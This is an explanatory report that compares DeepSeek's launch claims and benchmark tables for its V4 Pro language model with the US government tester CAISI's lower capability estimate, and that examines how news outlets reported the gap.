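# DeepSeek V4 Pro: the April 2026 launch claims compared with the US government's May 2026 test results

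## The model, the government tester and the dispute

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and computer code, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company released it on 24 April 2026 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run it. On 1 May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own test results, which rated the model less capable than DeepSeek's figures suggested.

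The dispute is about how far V4 Pro was behind the frontier, the most capable models available at a given time. CAISI (2026) wrote that, according to DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6, from the US company Anthropic, and GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which were both then about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, it performed like GPT-5, an OpenAI model about eight months old. This gap is usually called capability lag, the time between a model's release and the release of the earliest frontier model that performed as well.

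DeepSeek and CAISI both placed V4 Pro behind the best US models, but they disagreed about how far behind it was and used largely different tests to measure the gap. DeepSeek estimated in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that the model trailed the frontier by roughly 3 to 6 months on reasoning tests. The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's data, so comparing two months with eight slightly overstates the dispute.

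### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro alongside V4 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. In the launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) called the release a preview but also claimed performance "rivaling the world's top closed-source models". The April and May 2026 scores apply only to that preview version.

The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word that the model handles as one unit), according to the model card, a short fact sheet from DeepSeek (2026). V4 Pro contains many separate blocks of parameters, known as experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token, so only about 3% of the parameters are used at a time. The active count largely determines how much computation each token requires, but all 1.6 trillion parameters must still be stored and ready for use.

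For that reason, "anyone can run it" needs some qualification. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented data-centre chips, and a home computer would not be powerful enough. The legal barrier is much lower. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence that lets people use, change and resell what it covers, so an outside tester needs neither DeepSeek's permission nor its servers. By contrast, testers can use closed models such as GPT-5.4 only through a service that the models' makers control or license.

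V4 Pro works with text only. Its context length, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is one million tokens, enough for several long novels or a large body of code. It has three reasoning modes: in Non-think it answers straight away, in Think High it writes out its reasoning before answering, and in Think Max it reasons at the greatest length DeepSeek allows. DeepSeek's headline results are for Think Max, and CAISI also tested at the maximum setting, so the mode doesn't explain why their conclusions differ.

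### CAISI

CAISI is a small research unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI and make it the AI industry's main point of contact in the government (NIST, 2025).

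Under voluntary agreements with US companies, CAISI tests their strongest models before release for capabilities that bear on national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Its duties also include assessing "adversary" AI systems, their spread abroad and any hidden vulnerabilities in them.

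That release announced CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, on 30 September 2025. The evaluation compared three older DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks and found the best US model ahead on almost all of them. On 12 December 2025 CAISI followed with an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. The next evaluation in the series, of V4 Pro in May 2026, covers capability and cost, but not censorship or resistance to attack, which the first had included.

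Both parties to the dispute have a stake in it. DeepSeek sells access to its models, and CAISI belongs to a department whose secretary greeted the September 2025 results with "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That statement is a reason to look closely at CAISI's choice of tests, but it is not evidence that any particular score is wrong. CAISI published enough of its method and results for outsiders to check much of the argument.

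Chris Fall, who became the centre's director in April 2026, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. Formally, it still reports to the director of NIST, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, and the mandate on its home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes evaluating adversary systems.

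The centre's working arrangements look less settled. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre had no permanent director, had a budget of $10 million a year and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The last point came from two former officials who spoke anonymously. The story also said the centre no longer published its research. This is slightly overstated, because NIST lists guidance on handling incidents in AI training and testing that the centre issued under its new name. However, members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped appearing. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April, before all of this except the turnover in directors. One director lasted only days that month before Fall replaced him.

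### The models in the comparison

Both readings date V4 Pro by comparing it with other companies' models, so the argument depends partly on when those models were released. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported that GPT-5.4 launched on 5 March 2026, fifty days before V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, dates Opus 4.6 to February, which makes it between eight and twelve weeks older than V4 Pro. "About two months" is therefore a fair rounding for both gaps.

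| Model | Maker | Release | Basis for the date | Part in the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | CAISI: about eight months before its evaluation | V4 Pro's nearest match on CAISI's tests |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | CAISI | A match for V4 Pro on DeepSeek's data |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | Nolan | A match for V4 Pro on DeepSeek's data |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | By 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek named it at V4 Pro's launch | Ahead of V4 Pro on world knowledge, by DeepSeek's account |
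| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | By 1 May 2026 | CAISI published scores for it | CAISI's reference model for cost |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | By 1 May 2026 | CAISI published scores for it | The strongest model in CAISI's results table |

By the time CAISI published, OpenAI had already moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which is also in the table. Even a model fully level with GPT-5.4 would therefore have been a step behind the frontier.

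This report describes the spring of 2026. Chinese and US companies have since released stronger models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in China in June 2026 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the US.

### How the tests work

An invented task can illustrate most of the terms in the dispute. Suppose an open-source calendar program has a bug that moves a weekly 9:00 meeting to 10:00 when the clocks change. The model has to repair the code, and a set of automatic checks then tests whether the repair works.

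A **benchmark** is a fixed collection of such tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. If a benchmark has 200 repair jobs and gives one point for each program that passes its checks, a model that fixes 150 programs scores 75%. This is a **self-reported score** if the model's developer ran the test and published the result. The score may be accurate, but the developer also chose which benchmarks to run and which results to publish.

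**Reasoning effort** is the setting for how long a model reasons before it answers. On a low setting, the model might subtract an hour from the meeting time, which fixes the spring clock change but gives the wrong time after the autumn one. On a high setting, it may write several pages of working, identify the problem and store the meeting in local time instead. More effort tends to raise scores on hard tasks and always costs more, so scores are hard to interpret without knowing the setting used. Companies label their top settings differently. CAISI tested V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 at "max" and the OpenAI models at "xhigh".

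In the simple form of the calendar task, the tester pastes the faulty function into a prompt and the model replies once with a corrected version. In the other form, the model gets a command line and the whole program, and has to find the faulty file, edit it, run the checks, read the error messages and try again. A benchmark that uses the second form is called an **agentic benchmark**. It is closer to what programmers do, and a model can fail it in more ways. For example, the model might misread an error message on the fifth step and work on the wrong file for the next twenty.

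To use a command line, a model needs other software to pass its commands to the computer, return the output and decide when to stop. This software, with its tools, instructions and limits, is called the **harness**. The same model can get different scores on the same 200 tasks with different harnesses, for example if one has a search tool that finds every mention of time zones in the calendar code and another leaves the model to open the files one by one. CAISI tested V4 Pro with the basic agent that comes with the testing software Inspect, but DeepSeek was free to use a different harness.

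Changing the instructions alone can change a model's score. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt that Z.ai recommended, telling the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt.

The **token budget** caps how much text a model may read and write on one task. If the calendar program is long, a model that reads all of it and reasons at length can hit the cap before finishing the repair, which counts as a failure. A low budget therefore penalises a model that is slow but would eventually finish. Testers set very different budgets. CAISI allowed V4 Pro 500,000 tokens, by a weighted count, for each task on a public benchmark of software repairs, and a million on two harder benchmarks. UK AISI and CAISI's later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)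 allowed Moonshot's Kimi K3 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a company network.

The model may have seen the answer before. The calendar program is open source, so its maintainers may have fixed the bug years ago and left both the discussion and the corrected code on the web. Developers train language models on vast amounts of web text (V4 Pro's training began with 33 trillion tokens), which could easily include the fix. **Contamination** is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating, and it can inflate the scores of American models as well as Chinese ones. A contaminated model may produce the right repair from memory and then fail on a similar bug in a program it was not trained on.

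The usual defence is a **held-out benchmark**, whose tasks are not public, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. For example, a tester might write a new calendar program, plant a bug in it and publish neither. One of the two held-out sets in CAISI's evaluation is labelled "semi-private" because a limited number of outside parties may have seen its tasks. The drawback of keeping tasks secret is that outsiders cannot check them for mistakes or rerun the test.

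A model can score low on a held-out benchmark for more than one reason. Suppose it fixes 75% of the public bugs but only 45% of the secret ones. It may have memorised some of the public fixes, or the secret bugs may be harder or require a skill that the public set hardly tests, such as rewriting the whole calendar program in another programming language. Telling these explanations apart requires other models' scores on the same two sets. If a rival drops only from 75% to 70%, the difficulty of the secret tasks cannot fully explain this model's drop to 45%, though a real difference in skill still could.

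## What DeepSeek and the first news reports said

DeepSeek acknowledged in its Chinese announcement that V4 Pro was still behind Opus 4.6 when Opus 4.6 reasoned before answering, but its English announcement didn't mention Opus 4.6. This comparison later caused the most confusion, and some news outlets reported that V4 Pro had overtaken Opus 4.6.

### The English announcement

DeepSeek's broadest claim in the English text was that V4 Pro's performance was "rivaling the world's top closed-source models". The claim doesn't specify a model or test, and "rivaling" could mean slightly ahead, level or slightly behind. DeepSeek also made three narrower claims: that V4 Pro was the best open model on agentic coding benchmarks; that it led all open models in world knowledge and trailed only Gemini 3.1 Pro; and that it beat every open model in mathematics, science and coding and rivalled the top closed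 ones.

Most of DeepSeek's claims in English compared V4 Pro with other open models, mainly Chinese ones. It named only one US model as a competitor, and said that model was ahead. It never wrote that V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 overall. The company posted the same wording on X, and ended the announcement by asking readers to rely only on its official accounts for DeepSeek news.

DeepSeek's own scores mostly support these claims, with exceptions. On the model card's four benchmarks for repairing software or working at a command line, V4 Pro scored higher than Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, another open model, on two and lower on two. Its larger deficit was on SWE Pro, a set of difficult repair jobs, where DeepSeek listed 55.4% for V4 Pro and 58.6% for Kimi. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, the company more modestly called the model "on par with" Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on public agentic benchmarks.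 The exception to the reasoning claim is smaller, with V4 Pro scoring 90.1% and Kimi 90.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Whether V4 Pro trailed only Gemini in world knowledge depends on how that is measured. On SimpleQA-Verified, which asks short factual questions, V4 Pro scored 57.9%, compared with 75.6% for Gemini, about 46% for Opus 4.6 and slightly less for GPT-5.4. On MMLU-Pro, which is more like a university exam covering many subjects, Opus 4.6 also scored higher than V4 Pro.

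### The Chinese announcement

DeepSeek's Chinese announcement, published on WeChat, is longer than the English one and in places more candid. According to an unofficial English translation on the developer site DEV Community, DeepSeek said its own staff were now using V4 as their model for agentic coding. It said they found V4 more pleasant to use than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, and the quality of its work close to that of Opus 4.6 in non-thinking mode. DeepSeek conceded that V4 Pro still trailed Opus 4.6 in thinking mode.

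Reasoning usually helps most on work like agentic coding, so "close to Opus 4.6 without thinking" compares V4 Pro with a strong model on one of its weaker settings. The benchmark tables instead compare both models at maximum effort.

Unlike a benchmark score, the statement reports the impressions of employees judging their employer's product, and the announcement doesn't give the number of people, the tasks or the V4 Pro setting they used. Still, a company has little reason to invent an unflattering comparison, so the admission about thinking mode is more believable than the praise. The admission also fits the technical report, in which DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro beat Sonnet 4.5 in an internal evaluation and approached Opus 4.5, the version before Opus 4.6.

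The Wall Street Journal reported on the WeChat post. Hwang summarised the Journal's story for the South Korean outlet DigitalToday and included both the comparison and the admission. *China’s DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*, a brief on the technology and security site OODA Loop, also included both. The two accounts name the same four Chinese rivals in much the same terms, so they may well be based on one story and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

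Other outlets shortened the passage and left out the admission. The versions on the Chinese technology site Yesky (2026) and the Taiwanese financial site cnyes (2026) ended with the claim that V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6 with thinking turned off. The Chinese trade site ChinaZ (2026) omitted Opus 4.6 and kept only the favourable comparison with Sonnet 4.5. *China's DeepSeek Releases New AI Models*, from the retail-investor site Stocktwits, kept the whole passage.

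| Outlet | Better to use than Sonnet 4.5 | Close to Opus 4.6 without thinking | Behind Opus 4.6 with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OODA Loop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stocktwits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yesky | Yes | Yes | Omitted |
| cnyes | Yes | Yes | Omitted |
| ChinaZ | Yes | Omitted | Omitted |

The shortened versions are all true, but a reader of Yesky or cnyes who didn't know that Opus 4.6 had two modes could easily conclude that V4 Pro had nearly caught up with it.

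### The launch chart and the choice of benchmarks

DeepSeek's announcement includes a benchmark graphic for V4 Pro, and its technical report opens with a chart comparing V4 Pro at maximum effort with its competitors. The model card lists 22 benchmarks and gives scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 of them. Opus 4.6 was ahead on 13 and V4 Pro on eight.

A shorter list of benchmarks can give the opposite impression. *DeepSeek is back*, an article in the Indian newspaper Mint, reprinted eight of the 22 rows. V4 Pro leads on four of the seven that include a score for Opus 4.6, whereas Opus 4.6 leads on a clear majority of the comparisons in the full list. Mint copied the numbers correctly, and its selection isn't obviously slanted, since it includes several tests that V4 Pro lost.

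The remaining row in Mint's table is Codeforces, a rating based on competitive programming problems. V4 Pro's 3206 was the highest rating DeepSeek listed, above GPT-5.4 (3168) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (3052). DeepSeek gave no rating for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so these figures don't show how V4 Pro compares with it.

### The news reports, from the strongest to the most guarded

ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, made the strongest claim, that V4 Pro had surpassed both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But DeepSeek's technical report had placed the model "marginally short of GPT-5.4" on reasoning tests, as part of an estimate that it lagged by 3 to 6 months.

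The Japanese news site GIGAZINE ran a headline about V4 Pro outperforming Opus 4.6. The article itself claimed only that V4 Pro did so "in multiple tests", which is correct, since it scored higher on eight. The headline implied that V4 Pro was better overall, but DeepSeek's table, if anything, shows Opus 4.6 ahead overall.

GIGAZINE also reported that V4 Pro ranked first on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions written by specialists in many subjects. But in DeepSeek's table, V4 Pro scored 37.7% without tools, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (44.4%), Opus 4.6 (40.0%) and GPT-5.4 (39.8%). It did beat the two other open models in the table, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, so GIGAZINE may have mistaken a lead among open models for a lead among all models. The mistake can't have come from the version of the exam that allows tools, because V4 Pro's 48.2% was the lowest score of all six models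 there.

Mint reported in its headline that DeepSeek claimed to surpass ChatGPT and Gemini "in key benchmarks", which is defensible if Codeforces and Apex Shortlist, a set of hard mathematics problems, are key benchmarks. The article was more mixed and contained errors in both directions. It said V4 Pro tied for first on SWE Verified, another set of software repairs, but Mint's own table shows Opus 4.6 ahead at 80.8%, with V4 Pro and Gemini both at 80.6%. That 0.2-point difference is far too small to mean anything. Mint also said V4 Pro trailed its American counterparts in general knowledge, but on SimpleQA-Verified, its example, V4 Pro trailed only Gemini and beat the other two by more than 11 points.

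TestingCatalog's *DeepSeek released 3 new open source V4 models* (2026) made a weaker claim, that V4 Pro was "neck-and-neck" with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a reasonable summary of many rows in the table, such as BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, where Opus 4.6 led by 83.7% to 83.4%. It fits other rows badly. Opus 4.6 was almost ten points ahead on a test of answering questions across a million tokens of documents, and V4 Pro was more than 14 points ahead on one set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. Stocktwits used "nearly" in its headline, which is closer to DeepSeek's own account.

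The larger outlets were generally more careful, mainly because they made clear which claims came from DeepSeek. Fortune's *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) attributed the favourable comparisons with US models to DeepSeek and followed them directly with the company's own estimate of how far behind it was. The technology site The Next Web did much the same in *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) also attributed the claim to be the most powerful open-source platform to DeepSeek.

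*China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* (Muller, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, quoted DeepSeek's claim that V4 Pro was "only slightly outperformed" by Gemini 3.1 Pro on world knowledge. It made no comparison with Opus 4.6. The claim is fair for a Chinese-language set of factual questions, where V4 Pro scored 84.4% and Gemini 85.9%, but not for SimpleQA-Verified, where Gemini led by nearly 18 points. DW quoted DeepSeek accurately, but readers could not tell from the quotation that the company's own table partly contradicted it.

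TechNode's two-paragraph item *DeepSeek V4 preview now available with open source access* (2026) had the most cautious wording at launch. It described V4 Pro's overall capabilities as "approaching those of some leading proprietary models".

### Newer rivals and an early dissent

Much of the coverage treated Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as the models to beat, although their makers had already released newer ones. The price list in programmer Simon Willison's same-day post, *DeepSeek V4—almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price* (Willison, 2026), includes Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 that week, only hours before V4 Pro according to Mint, so DeepSeek could not reasonably have included it in its tables.

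Willison also pointed out that the benchmarks were self-reported, and he tried the models himself. He informally tests models by asking them to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. V4 Pro drew a solid bicycle with slightly jagged spokes, and a pelican with an oversized body and a single wing. Willison preferred the bicycle from the smaller V4 Flash. He didn't present this as a measurement, and one drawing from each model is too few to measure their ability. He was mainly interested in V4 Pro's price, which was $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for GPT-5.4.

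Three days after the launch, the research firm Trivium China published a short note, *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026). Trivium judged that V4 "clearly lags behind leading US models" and, citing two WeChat posts, that it might not even beat the best Chinese ones. Scepticism about V4 Pro therefore began before the US government's CAISI published its eight-month estimate four days later. The note does not corroborate that estimate, because it put no number on the lag and reported no tests of its own.

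The favourable articles call for the same caution because their benchmark scores came from DeepSeek. Ten articles placing V4 Pro near the frontier are little better evidence than the one table behind them. The coverage does show how the claim spread. Headlines reported a lead on some tests as a general lead, and summaries left out an admission made in Chinese. Judging how capable the model was requires examining the scores themselves and how DeepSeek obtained them.

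## The scores in DeepSeek's technical report

Most of the launch coverage relied on scores from DeepSeek's technical report. In those scores, V4 Pro trailed both of the US models it supposedly matched on most of the benchmarks they shared. It trailed Opus 4.6 on 13 of 21, and it trailed GPT-5.4 on ten of 17, led on six and tied on one. But most of its deficits to Opus 4.6 were small and several of its leads were large, so the scores can also support a claim that the models were about level.

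### The main results table

The 13 rows below come from a 22-row table that DeepSeek published in both the model card and the technical report. V4 Pro leads and trails in roughly the same proportion here as in the full table. DeepSeek listed V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 at "max" effort, GPT-5.4 at "xhigh" and Gemini 3.1 Pro at "high". Scores run from 0 to 100, except on GDPval-AA, which uses an Elo rating, as in chess. A dash marks a cell that DeepSeek left blank.

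| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | Short factual questions | 57.9 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 75.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90.1 | 91.3 | 93.0 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Very hard specialist questions | 37.7 | 40.0 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | 93.5 | 88.8 | – | 91.7 |
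| HMMT, February 2026 | Problems from a Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament | 95.2 | 96.2 | 97.7 | 94.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad-style mathematics, marked on the final answer | 89.8 | 75.3 | 91.4 | 81.0 |
| Apex Shortlist | Hard contest mathematics | 90.2 | 85.9 | 78.1 | 89.1 |
| MRCR 1M | Finding passages in up to a million tokens of text | 83.5 | 92.9 | – | 76.3 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Multi-step jobs at a command line | 67.9 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
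| SWE Pro | Difficult software repairs | 55.4 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
| BrowseComp | Tracking down obscure facts on the web | 83.4 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| MCPAtlas | Using outside software tools and services | 73.6 | 73.8 | 67.2 | 69.2 |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | Professional office work | 1554 | 1619 | 1674 | 1314 |

V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 on 13 benchmarks, eight of them by less than two points, and leads on eight, all by at least 2.5 points. DeepSeek's table has no margins of error, but differences of a point or less, such as those on HMMT, BrowseComp and MCPAtlas, could easily reverse in a rerun.

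V4 Pro therefore does better on average scores than on the number of rows it wins. It shares 21 rows with Opus 4.6, and on the 20 that use a 0-to-100 scale, it leads by an average of one point. On the 15 such rows it shares with GPT-5.4, it trails by an average of 0.1 points. CAISI summarised DeepSeek's data as showing a model about as capable as these two, which fairly describes the averages.

An average over such different tests is a crude measure, though, and a few rows can change which model comes out ahead. Without IMOAnswerBench and SimpleQA-Verified, V4 Pro's two largest leads, its average would be about 0.3 points below that of Opus 4.6. Neither method of adding up the table shows V4 Pro clearly ahead of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

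V4 Pro did better against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 21 rows with scores for both models, it led on 11, trailed on nine and tied on one. Gemini's leads include some of the widest in the table, such as one of more than 22 points on Apex, another set of very hard contest problems.

### Where V4 Pro led and where it trailed

V4 Pro outscores Opus 4.6 on eight tests, six of which use either contest problems or short factual questions. The four with contest problems, in mathematics or programming, are IMOAnswerBench, LiveCodeBench, Apex and Apex Shortlist. Of the two with factual questions, one is in English and the other in Chinese. The remaining two are Terminal Bench and Toolathlon, which tests a model on a wide range of software tools.

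V4 Pro's largest lead over Opus 4.6, 89.8 to 75.3 on IMOAnswerBench, may reflect a poor result for Opus 4.6 more than an exceptional one for V4 Pro. Opus 4.6 scored lowest of the six models listed for that benchmark, below both Kimi K2.6 (86.0) and GLM-5.1 (83.8), and GPT-5.4 scored higher than V4 Pro. Yet Opus 4.6 beat V4 Pro on the HMMT problems, which are also contest mathematics. Opus 4.6 may be weak on the IMOAnswerBench problems, or the test settings may not have suited it.

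The lead on factual questions is easier to explain, because SimpleQA-Verified mainly tests how many facts a model stores, and larger models tend to store more. *DeepSeek-V4* gives this as the reason for the gap between V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash, which scored only 34.1 on the same questions at maximum effort. Storing more facts is useful, but it is weak evidence of how well a model reasons or carries out a long task.

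V4 Pro was weaker on agentic work, where it trailed Opus 4.6 on seven of nine benchmarks and GPT-5.4 on five of seven. On GDPval-AA, it was 65 points behind Opus 4.6 and 120 behind GPT-5.4. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 4.6 would therefore win about 59% of head-to-head comparisons with V4 Pro, and GPT-5.4 would win about 67%.

V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by more than nine points on both tests with a million tokens of context, a notable weakness because very long context was DeepSeek's main technical selling point for V4. Hugging Face, which hosts the model's weights, read more detailed results off a chart in the technical report for its launch-day post, also called *DeepSeek-V4*. On a version of MRCR with eight hidden items, V4 Pro's accuracy stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and fell to 0.59 at a million. V4 Pro still beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on both long-context rows of the main table.

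One of the most impressive results DeepSeek reported, a score of 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, is not in that table. The system it used drafted proofs in ordinary language and then wrote them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *Benchmarks* (2026), an unsigned web page that transcribes the technical report's charts, lists another system, Axiom, with the same score. The comparison includes neither Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4, so it can't help date V4 Pro.

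### DeepSeek's estimate of the lag

DeepSeek's estimate of "approximately 3 to 6 months" applies only to reasoning. DeepSeek based it on V4 Pro outperforming GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but falling marginally short of the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The ordering makes a lag of a few months plausible, but DeepSeek didn't explain how it estimated the lag from the ordering. Its main table has no columns for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.0 Pro, so readers can check only the comparison with the newer pair. "Marginally short" fairly describes V4 Pro's deficits to GPT-5.4 of 2.5 points on HMMT and 1.6 points on IMOAnswerBench, but not its 15.8-point deficit on Apex, where V4 Pro scored 38.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 54.1.

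DeepSeek's estimate of how far V4 Pro lags is less flattering than much of the launch coverage. V4 Pro came out 50 days after GPT-5.4 and fell short of it, so it was more than 50 days behind. DeepSeek could have estimated the gap at "about two months" and few readers would have objected. Its upper figure of six months is two months below CAISI's eight, although CAISI's figure also covers cybersecurity and software engineering.

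DeepSeek called V4 Pro "slightly worse than frontier closed models" on public agentic benchmarks, but did not estimate that gap in months. Elsewhere in the technical report, it wrote that V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 all still lagged behind closed models on coding tasks. Both statements are consistent with the seven scores on which V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6.

### DeepSeek's in-house studies

DeepSeek argued that standard benchmarks often fail to reflect what users experience, and added several tests of its own. These tests are harder to check than the public benchmarks because DeepSeek wrote the tasks, ran the models and organised the marking.

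The most relevant test is a coding test based on DeepSeek's own work. The company collected about 200 tasks from more than 50 engineers, including new features, bug fixes and fault diagnosis, and kept 30 after checking their quality. Each task came with the original code, a working environment and a human-written marking scheme. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the pass rates, and the task counts below are calculated from them.

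| Model | Pass rate | Tasks out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, maximum effort | 67% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 73% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 80% | 24 |

V4 Pro finished one task behind Opus 4.5 and four behind Opus 4.6 with thinking turned on. These gaps are uncertain because there were only 30 tasks. A 95% confidence interval for V4 Pro's pass rate runs from about 49% to 81%, which includes all three Opus scores. The result is still useful because V4 Pro trailed on tasks from DeepSeek's own engineers, where DeepSeek might have expected an advantage.

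The 80% score supports DeepSeek's admission in its Chinese announcement that V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 in thinking mode. The table has no entry for Opus 4.6 without thinking, so it doesn't directly support the announcement's more favourable comparison with that mode.

V4 Pro did better in a study of Chinese office work. DeepSeek wrote 30 tasks covering 13 industries, such as finance, law and education, and ran V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on them at maximum effort. It then asked people to compare the results. The judges did not know which model had produced each document. V4 Pro won or tied 63% of the comparisons.

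V4 Pro was ahead of Opus 4.6, but by less than the headline figure suggests, because that figure counts ties as successes. According to *Benchmarks*, V4 Pro won 55% of the comparisons on analysis tasks, tied 8% and lost 37%. On writing new documents, it won 52%, tied 10% and lost 38%. If ties also count as successes for Opus 4.6, it scored 45% on analysis and 48% on writing.

DeepSeek also reported that V4 Pro sometimes missed formatting instructions, was worse at condensing long texts into short summaries, and designed slides that needed substantial improvement. The blind judging makes the study more credible than an ordinary staff test, but 30 tasks in Chinese can't establish that V4 Pro was better at office work in general. Opus 4.6 scored higher than V4 Pro on GDPval-AA, which also covers professional work.

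For Chinese writing, DeepSeek used much larger samples and a different opponent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the best outside model for this task in DeepSeek's own evaluations. Over 3,170 everyday writing requests, such as reports, emails and advertisements, V4 Pro won 62.7% of the comparisons and Gemini won 34.1%. In creative writing, V4 Pro won 77.5% on quality and 60.0% on following instructions. On harder prompts, DeepSeek compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which was already a generation old, and Opus 4.5 won by 52.0% to 45.9%.

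DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who had used V4 Pro for agentic coding in their daily work. It asked whether the model was ready to be their main coding model, compared with other frontier models. Of these respondents, 52% said yes, 39% leaned towards yes and fewer than 9% said no. Respondents also complained of trivial mistakes, misread prompts and occasional overthinking. The survey is weak evidence of capability because the respondents worked for DeepSeek and may have had reasons other than quality to prefer its model, such as price or company policy.

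### The mathematics prompt

DeepSeek used a special prompt when it tested V4 Pro on mathematics at maximum effort. The standard prompt was an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The special one added a request for a rigorous proof that the answer was correct, which DeepSeek said was meant "to elicit deeper reasoning". The special prompt is separate from the system prompt that DeepSeek builds into Think Max for all users.

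CAISI found with GLM-5.2 that a better prompt can make a real difference. DeepSeek didn't publish V4 Pro's maximum-effort scores with the standard prompt, so the size of the effect on V4 Pro is unknown. Its published scores for V4 Pro's High mode, which used the standard prompt and less reasoning, give a rough check.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro, High, standard prompt | V4 Pro, Max, special prompt | Opus 4.6 |
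|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 88.0 | 89.8 | 75.3 |
| Apex | 27.4 | 38.3 | 34.5 |
| Apex Shortlist | 85.5 | 90.2 | 85.9 |

The prompt can't explain V4 Pro's lead on IMOAnswerBench, because V4 Pro was already almost 13 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in High mode. It could explain the leads on Apex and Apex Shortlist, where V4 Pro trailed in High mode. Without those two leads, V4 Pro's record against Opus 4.6 would change from 8 wins and 13 losses to 6 wins and 15 losses.

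That is probably too harsh. V4 Flash got the standard prompt in both modes, and it still gained about 14 points on each of the two Apex sets when it moved from High to Max, more than V4 Pro did. Longer reasoning alone can therefore produce gains of this size, and the special prompt may have added little.

### Blank cells and rivals' scores

V4 Pro has a score in every row of the main table, but the other five models have 15 blank cells between them. DeepSeek wrote that the services for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 were too busy to answer its queries, which may account for up to eight blanks. It left GPT-5.4 out of both million-token tests because OpenAI's service failed to respond to a large share of queries. DeepSeek gave no reason for the remaining five blanks, which include Opus 4.6 on Codeforces and GPT-5.4 on LiveCodeBench.

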